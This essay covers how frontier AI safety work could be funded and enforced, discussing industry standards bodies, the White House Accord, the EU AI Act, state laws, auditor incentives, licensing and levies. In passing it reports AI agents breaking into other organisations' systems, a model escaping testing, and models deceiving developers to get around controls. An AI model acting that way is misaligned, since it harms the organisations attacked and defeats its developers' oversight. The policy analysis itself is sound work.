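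In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were found sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent the owner a harsh letter about its management, and senior executives left the following year. INPO could apply this pressure partly because the federal regulator had already closed the plant. A company that left INPO would also risk losing its insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer requires membership.

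American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed to this, but regulators also became stricter and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much. Its members had less reason to compete than AI developers do. Most were local monopolies that lost little by helping one another, and a serious accident at one plant could have closed all the others.

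An AI standards body would need its own way to make leaving costly. Congress could require membership, as it does for brokers. Until then, the government could buy AI services only from companies that meet approved standards, as Thomas suggests. This would matter most to developers that want government contracts. Large business customers or cloud companies could make a similar demand, but a developer that sells mainly to individuals might still find it cheaper to leave.

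### The proposals of June and July 2026

In June 2026, Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Industry would fund FARO, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. FARO could pay market salaries to attract AI experts, and some of its staff would have clearance to see classified information.

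A company would have to join if it had developed a frontier model. Google suggests starting with models whose training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It recognises that this is a poor measure of risk and wants to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model has the capabilities to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This test is narrower than alignment, because a model could deceive its developer without being useful for any of these purposes.

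At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety plan. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also confirm to the FARO that it had followed the plan and applied suitable tests. Later audits could check models against common technical standards. Until then, audits would do little to equalise costs, because auditors would judge each company against a plan it had written itself.

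Google also wants limits on the audits. Auditors would see a standard set of documents, companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before the final report, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. These terms would protect trade secrets, but a company could influence what the documents contain, and neither customers nor rivals would see what the auditor found. The proposal doesn't specify how much each company should pay.

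In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a personal essay that also called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Developers would reportedly submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Thomas writes that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year and imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, among its governors. A common 30-day review would prevent a developer from gaining a month on its rivals by skipping tests, but only if the body defined which updates counted as a release. Otherwise, a developer could introduce a major new capability through a series of small updates without review.

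Thomas, who had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, thinks these plans say too little about enforcement. His proposed body's staff would examine a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and would also review models used only inside the company. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to the body's board, then to a government agency and finally to a federal court. The agency would also approve the body's rules and budget, and could write a rule itself if the industry failed to produce an adequate one. This power matters because an industry body may save the most money by writing one set of rules and stopping there.

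Thomas would raise the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it, including users of foreign and open-weight models. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the charge as a share of computing expenditure. Anthropic spent $8.95bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a 0.1% charge on all of that would have raised about $9m. Developers would have less influence over the body than if they paid it directly, although Google, one of the largest sellers of computing power, is also a developer.

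The Trump administration considered a similar body. Thomas cites a July Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan at the time. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order later failed to win enough support within the administration. The administration never published the plan, so its rules on fees and membership are unknown.

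### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that its talks with Anthropic and Google that month were also about a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

Most other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

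The group would set rules for reporting incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what companies must do to keep their voluntary commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The planners disagreed about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some planners thought it had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

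The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to find agreement within the industry first. This was difficult because some of the industry opposed the idea. 李's Chinese summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the collapse of the White House plan to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Some of the companies' representatives still hoped to involve the government later.

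By early December 2026, the companies did not appear to have announced a launch. The September reports don't mention a funding rule or explain how SAFA would punish a member that broke its standards. The planners had not decided who could join. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards might later cover any of them whose models became capable enough.

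If SAFA begins in this form, it will resemble NERC before 2005 more than FINRA. Members could leave without losing the right to sell their products, and competition law would limit a private body's power to order rivals to delay their models. A common format for incident reports would still make companies easier to compare, and governments could later make SAFA's tests compulsory.

The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Her appointment would be a potential conflict of interest, because METR evaluates models for Anthropic and OpenAI, and SAFA would decide which auditors were qualified. SAFA could require advisers to withdraw from decisions about their own organisations. The list was tentative, and the planners had not yet formally approached some of the people on it.

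### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September. Unlike SAFA, it is a public agreement that includes Meta. Each company promised four things:

- to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking other systems
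- to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- to appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to develop standards and best practices, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes much of the accord. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

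The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls that monitor the alignment of its models. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then, which is a weaker promise than the others.

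These deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor on time. But the government can't fine a company for missing them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

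The accord also does little to equalise costs. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. One company could spend $100m on monitoring and hire a demanding evaluator while another spent $2m and hired a lenient one, and both could claim compliance. If customers can't tell the difference, the careful company still bears the extra cost alone.

Auditors have noticed this problem too. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls the lack of rules for auditors a giant loophole (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that credible rules would stop firms that do poor work from undercutting those that do it properly. Both work for firms that could benefit from stricter requirements, but they are probably right about the incentive,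 because a company that wants only a certificate has reason to choose the cheapest and least demanding auditor.

### Payers and their judges

Credit-rating agencies are the standard warning about this arrangement. Bond issuers pay the agencies to rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis they could choose whichever agency gave the best rating. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of mortgage securities. It later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. Poor models and falling house prices contributed to the downgrades, but the agencies also had a financial reason not to examine the securities too closely.

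A compulsory standards body avoids part of this problem. A broker can't move from FINRA to a more lenient competitor, so FINRA doesn't lose fees when it punishes a firm. But under the White House Accord, each AI company chooses its auditor and can switch the next year, much as a bond issuer could switch rating agencies.

An experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat and 473 industrial plants. Normally, a plant hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat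 some measurements. In the second year, they also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

An AI standards body could copy this method. Developers would pay into a common pool, and the body would choose the auditors and check some of their work. But alignment is harder to measure than pollution, and only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. Assigning auditors at random would do little if most of the qualified ones already work for the developer being audited.

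Central payment also doesn't stop developers from influencing the rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, and Thomas recommends a similar majority of independent governors for AI. Both the industry governors and the existing independent governors would have to support any new independent governor, and the government could veto a candidate. This should prevent the largest companies from filling the independent seats with their friends. It may also favour uncontroversial candidates, since the industry governors could block anyone they consider too strict.

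Thomas expects members to want rules enforced against their rivals, because complying with a rule costs some companies less than others. This seems likely for a test that some developers pass and others fail, but less likely for one that would embarrass every developer, since they might all prefer not to have it. In that case, a government supervisor that can write the rule itself is better protection than rivalry between members.

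Even an independent body can miss serious misconduct. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received several warnings about Allen Stanford's $7bn fraud years before it collapsed. The staff had not pursued them far enough, partly because they doubted that the certificates he sold fell within their authority. A standards body that covers only released models could likewise fail to pursue warnings about a dangerous model still in testing.

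### Small and open-weight developers

Large AI companies have a commercial reason to support rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are genuine, but he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

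The fees need not exclude anyone. Under FINRA's 2021 rates, D would pay only $450,000 a year. The greater obstacle is the fixed cost of compliance, such as the $20m release test, which D earlier refused to pay for because the test would have prevented only $16m in losses.

A standards body could solve this by running the tests itself and charging members in proportion to revenue. Testing all four companies' models would still cost $80m, but A would pay $48m, B $24m, C $7.2m and D $0.8m. D would now gain $15.2m from taking part, and A would still gain $912m. Pooling some implementation costs can therefore work when one company's failure would expose everyone else. Members would have to pay extra for additional models, because otherwise a small company could submit ten and leave the others to pay for most of the testing.

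Open-weight models are harder to fit into this arrangement because their developers may earn little and anyone can change a model after it passes. Thomas would make the companies that deploy such models responsible for meeting the standards. The government could test popular open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that pass. A company that wanted to use one would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. This would spare a small business from testing the model itself, but criminals would ignore the register.

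Exempting every model that is slightly behind the frontier would not work for long. If open-weight models are about four months behind, they will soon have the capabilities that justified testing the leading models this year. A threshold based on what a model can do would eventually cover them. If large developers set that threshold, they could make it low enough to burden their rivals or high enough to exclude their own cheaper products. Thomas would have the supervising agency set it, with the industry body only advising.

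### Meta and company-by-company responsibility

Meta has preferred to leave safety to each company. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards in September, but two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". He called the accord "a significant positive step" and said the controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology.

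There is a good argument for letting each company choose its own tests and safeguards. A developer knows its own models better than any committee does, and different models may need different safeguards. If every company used the same test, a flaw in it would leave them all exposed to the same failure. Separate approaches also let companies learn from one another's results and avoid giving three large developers control over the rules for everyone else.

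When each company is responsible for its own alignment work, it decides how much to spend and still has reasons to spend too little. Separate standards also make it hard to see which companies are doing less.

Meta and Google also haven't joined all of the agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined the White House Accord, the talks on SAFA and the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration in which ten AI companies and six governments agreed to follow common technical standards. Google has joined the accord and the SAFA talks but not the Paris call, and Meta has joined only the accord, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* and the reports on SAFA. It isn't clear how anyone would enforce the Paris call either.

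A standard can set a limit, such as a maximum rate of escape attempts, and let each developer choose its own safeguards to meet it. That would preserve most of the variety that makes Meta's approach attractive. Meta could keep its own controls as long as its models passed the same independent test as everyone else's.

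## Legal duties that every developer must meet

Legal duties are harder for a developer to avoid than voluntary standards, because it can leave a standards body, or never join, and still sell its models. If a government requires the same tests of every developer that sells in its market, B no longer loses customers to rivals that skip them, and the four companies don't have to reach an agreement first.

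Laws only work this way if someone enforces them. In *AI Has a 'Free Rider' Problem*, Juvshik compares AI developers to subway passengers, who might stop paying fares if there were no threat of punishment. He was writing about an open letter of March 2023 that asked developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Nobody could enforce the pause, and OpenAI and its competitors carried on.

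### When it pays to obey

Like a standards body's fines, a law deters a company that cares only about profit when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking it. If the law required the month of extra tests from the previous section, and B skipped them while A, C and D ran them, B would save the $20m cost of the tests and keep the $50m of profit that the delay would have destroyed. It would also take $150m from its waiting rivals, assuming this gain equals what it would have lost to them by testing alone. But it would spend $100m more on repairs and lawsuits. B would therefore gain $120m by breaking the law, before any penalty.

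The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly revenue, which is $900m for B. Facing a fine of that size, B does better to comply if it thinks its chance of being caught is above about 13%. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1m, so B would break the law even if it were certain to be caught, unless it feared some other loss, such as damage to its reputation.

A fine set as a share of revenue deters large companies more than small ones when compliance costs both the same. If a developer gained only the $20m it saved by skipping the tests, a 3% fine would deter A at a detection chance of just over 1%. D would risk a fine of only $30m, so deterring it would take a detection chance of about two in three.

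Laws that require developers to publish documents are easier to enforce than laws that require careful work, because violations are easier to detect. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety plan, but only somebody with access to its records can tell whether it ran a test properly. Most of the laws that now cover frontier developers require published documents.

### The European Union's AI Act

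Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but these duties already applied.

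Providers of more capable models have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. With some exceptions, the code also calls for signatories to bring in outside evaluators for models with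 systemic risk. The developers hire these evaluators themselves.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Losing access to the market could cost a developer more. If Europe provided a quarter of B's revenue, a three-month ban would cost B almost $1.9bn in sales, twice the maximum fine.

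Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the EU AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed, saying the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market.

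Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations might begin in December or January. At the time, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the answers.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties begin a year later. All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but their main duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500m in the previous year.

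These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1bn of property, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model that escapes its developer's control. When large developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

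| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models under the main duties | above 10²⁵ operations | above 10²⁶ | above 10²⁶ | above 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | none | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | no | from 2028 |
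| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

None of these laws requires a developer to look for better alignment methods or help pay for them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the common pattern as assessing risks and disclosing how the company manages them. Such duties spread part of the implementation cost across competitors but don't change who pays for research. They may encourage some research indirectly, since a company that has to publish a bad test result has a reason to find out how to improve it.

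The states also let each large developer write its own framework, then penalize developers that don't follow theirs. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. A developer can weaken its framework later, but in New York and Illinois it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. In New York and Illinois, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and took place during a test of hacking skills, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report it under these definitions.

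### Who pays the auditor, and how much

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and met the law's other safety and disclosure requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

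The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules remove the most direct financial pressure on the auditor, but the developer still chooses who does the audit. That leaves the conflict of interest that random assignment reduced in the Gujarat experiment.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. Each company pays a "pro rata" share, but neither act specifies the basis for calculating it. If an office cost $10m a year and the four developers split it equally, each would pay $2.5m. If they split it by revenue, A would pay $6m and D would pay $100,000.

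Neither act includes an estimate of developers' compliance costs. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that making a high-risk system worth about €170,000 compliant would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures predate the duties for general-purpose models and are a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

The cost of an Illinois audit depends mainly on how many specialists it needs. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at $1m a year. At that rate, ten specialists working for three months would cost $2.5m. A developer that skipped the audit and paid a $1m fine would save $1.5m. From the second violation, the maximum fine is $3m, which is $500,000 more than the audit would cost. This higher fine is only just large enough to deter developers, and only if the real cost is close to this guess. Only the attorney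 general can bring a case, and might count the missing audit and the missing report as two violations, which would strengthen the deterrent.

### Small companies and thresholds

A duty that costs every developer $20m takes 0.03% of A's revenue, 0.07% of B's, 0.2% of C's and 2% of D's. The usual remedy is to give developers below a certain size fewer duties. Under the state laws, a frontier developer with revenue of $500m or less only has to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, protect whistleblowers. D would not qualify for these lighter duties because its revenue is $1bn.

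As with a research charge, a threshold creates a jump in costs. A company that has $490m in revenue and keeps a fifth of it as profit makes $98m. If it grows past $500m and has to spend $20m a year on the main duties, it needs $590m in revenue to make the same profit. The laws count affiliates' revenue, so the company can't stay under the limit by splitting in two.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A company like Safe Superintelligence could train a very large model while earning almost nothing, and under the state laws it would be exempt from the safety framework and the Illinois audit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative proposal from June 2026, would close this gap by covering companies that earn more than $500m from AI or spend more than $1bn on AI research and development. It would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations.

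A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. The states do count later rounds of training towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by dividing the work into stages.

A threshold is a poor fit for safety tests that work only if every developer runs them. A subsidy or a shared testing service could lower D's cost instead.

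### A minimum share for safety research

A government could also require developers to spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. If a law set the same share, the sums could be large. A third of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be about $2bn.

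The difficulty is deciding what counts. Suppose B has a research budget of $12bn and spends $600m of it on alignment. To reach a third, it must find another $3.4bn. But B already spends $3bn on collecting human feedback, filtering offensive answers and securing its computers. If it can call all of this safety research, it must move only $400m. It could also call $1.2bn of ordinary research "product development". Its research budget would then fall to $10.8bn, a third of which is $3.6bn, so B would comply without doing any new work.

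A narrow definition would make relabelling harder but would exclude some useful work, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A company that spends honestly could still waste money if it runs short of ideas late in the year and meets its quota with an expensive experiment that nobody needs.

Computing power is easier to measure than money, because every experiment leaves a record of which chips it used and for how long. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning systems more intelligent than people, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team doing this research never received that much. An auditor with access to the records could have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise, although somebody would still have had to decide which experiments counted as alignment research.

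More recent laws and proposals specify particular work instead of a share of the budget. None of the four laws sets a spending minimum, and Anthropic's proposal calls for testing, independent evaluation and security without setting an amount. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, which is closer to a quota, though of time rather than money. An inspector can check this waiting period more easily than a budget, as long as the rule defines when training ends and which uses must wait.

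If a legislature wanted a spending share, it could count only money that leaves the company's control, such as grants awarded by an independent fund. Company B could not meet that quota by renaming its own departments. This rule would have the same effect as a levy, but a levy would be simpler for a government to collect.

### A federal agency that could block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied Anthropic's proposal, Amodei argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He compares AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. Under his plan, a qualified outside organisation would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a public agency or a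 private evaluator supervised by the government. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's proposal would also tie fines to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations.

OpenAI made its own proposal eight days earlier, but the evaluator it proposed could not stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The industry body Hassabis proposed would start with voluntary reviews. Of the three companies' leaders, only Amodei wants the government to have the power from the first day to block a model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

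There is a good case for letting a regulator block a model's release. A block comes before any harm, whereas a fine comes after it and does little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than it owns. Requiring approval also makes cheating easier to detect, because a regulator might never notice a skipped test but could hardly miss an unapproved model on public sale. Every developer would have to wait for approval, so none could gain by releasing a model without it.

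The American government has already blocked a model without any such law. On 12 June 2026, it used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to LawAI, a research institute, the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that the country had no clear answer on who should make such decisions, what evidence should justify them or how the public would know they were right. A statute could settle these questions in advance and give the affected company a right of appeal.

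Amodei accepts the objections that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules that come too early can miss the real dangers while adding useless paperwork. For this reason, Anthropic supported only disclosure laws until 2026. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to test for, and cites the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find flaws in software.

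But tests can miss dangerous models and flag safe ones. Suppose one new frontier model in 100 would cause $50bn of damage. Reviewers catch 60% of the dangerous models but also delay 10% of the safe ones, which costs $1bn each time. For every 100 models, the reviews prevent $30bn of damage on average and cost about $10bn. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviews would prevent $3bn of damage and still cost about $10bn. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement about licensing is about that.

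Delays could also grow. In the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, partly because the system is built on the assumption that most of them won't work. An AI agency could become similarly cautious, since officials get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they held back. A deadline would help, but the law would have to specify what happens when the agency misses it. If the model is then approved automatically, a developer has a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly.

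The power to block models could also be abused for political ends. A president could delay a model from a company that had criticised him or approve a friend's without proper scrutiny. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and require safeguards against favouritism. Approval rules also worry smaller developers, because the largest companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process. Axios reports that critics expect such rules to entrench those companies.

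Approval before release would not cover a model that stays inside the company, and an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In June, Axios quoted Toner suggesting regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. A licensing law would need a similar requirement to deal with loss of control. Violations would be harder to detect than under a rule that covered only releases, because inspectors would have to find unannounced models.

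### Moving away, lobbying and federal override

A company can't escape the state laws by moving its headquarters. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and Illinois's is similar. Because developers sell nationwide, the three laws have in effect created a national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

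A developer could escape one of these laws only by giving up its customers in that state. If 5% of each company's revenue came from New York and a fifth of that was profit, A would lose $600m a year by leaving and D would lose $10m. D might leave if complying with New York's law alone cost it $20m. But the three laws require much of the same work, so a developer that already complies with California's would save little by leaving New York. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, warned in December that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of strict states. Services are more likely to leave where states define the same duty differently.

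Lobbying to change a state's law can cost a developer less than leaving the state. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53, which became law a year later, doesn't require those audits. In New York, the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10m, and up to $30m for repeated violations. The governor then negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum fine to a tenth of the original. But developers don't always lobby against regulation. Anthropic supported all three state laws enacted so far.

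The federal government can also pressure states over their AI laws. In February, the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill failed in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its Republican sponsor plans to try again. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that only Congress can override state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

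Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June 2026 draft by two House members that would block state laws for three years. The next month, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

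Schruers's association, CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600bn better off through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561bn of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws and rests on CCIA's own assumptions, so it can't show what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a frontier developer.

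A single national law would solve the free-rider problem at least as well as three state laws, because every American developer would face the same duties. But if Congress required only a published safety plan and barred the states from asking for more, all developers could still spend too little on alignment, even though none would lose business by obeying. Anthropic therefore says Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed, and only on the risks that law covers.

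Politics has moved toward a federal law that sets a minimum and lets more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, outlined a new version of the bill that would take this approach, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Courts or officials would still have to decide which state laws are more protective, which may be difficult when one state demands yearly audits and another imposes larger fines.

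## Levies, subsidies, liability and insurance

The laws in the previous section make developers pay for safety plans, tests and audits of their own models, but they raise no money for alignment research. A levy can raise that money through a compulsory charge on developers, set by law and usually spent on a stated purpose. A 1% charge on the four developers' combined revenue of $100bn would pay for the $1bn programme. Each developer would owe the same as under the agreement to pay in proportion to revenue, but none could gain by withholding its share.

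A levy can also fund research that developers would not agree to fund among themselves. In an earlier example, each dollar spent on one project returned 80 cents to the four companies and $1.50 to everyone else. A government could make the companies pay the full cost or split it with taxpayers. If taxpayers covered 20 cents of each dollar, the companies would break even.

### Raising money or changing behaviour

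The 1% charge raises money but gives developers no reason to be careful. B owes $300m whether it tests a new model for a month or releases it untested. To change behaviour, a charge has to depend on what the company does. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax and would set it equal to the harm the company's decision is likely to cause other people.

In the earlier example, B gained $120m by skipping the month of tests while its rivals ran them. If there were a $150m charge for an untested release, B would run the tests. But the charge would then raise no money, so it couldn't fund a research programme that needs money every year.

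| Base of the charge | How a developer can owe less | Effect on safety | Income for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | sell less | little | steady |
| Computing power | train smaller models or run fewer experiments | uncertain, because safety work needs computing too | grows with the industry |
| Risk | add safeguards or drop dangerous uses | direct, if someone can measure the risk | falls as developers become safer |

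Of these bases, revenue is best for raising money and risk is best for changing behaviour. A government could combine them by halving the 1% charge for developers that run the tests. B would save $150m, enough to change its decision. D would save only $5m, less than the $20m the tests cost, so a small company would need a larger discount or a direct subsidy.

The charges in New York and Illinois pay only for running those states' laws, and Thomas's proposed charge on computing would pay for a standards body. Such a charge could also raise enough to fund alignment research. A 10% charge would have raised at least $593m from Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

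### What drug companies pay their regulator

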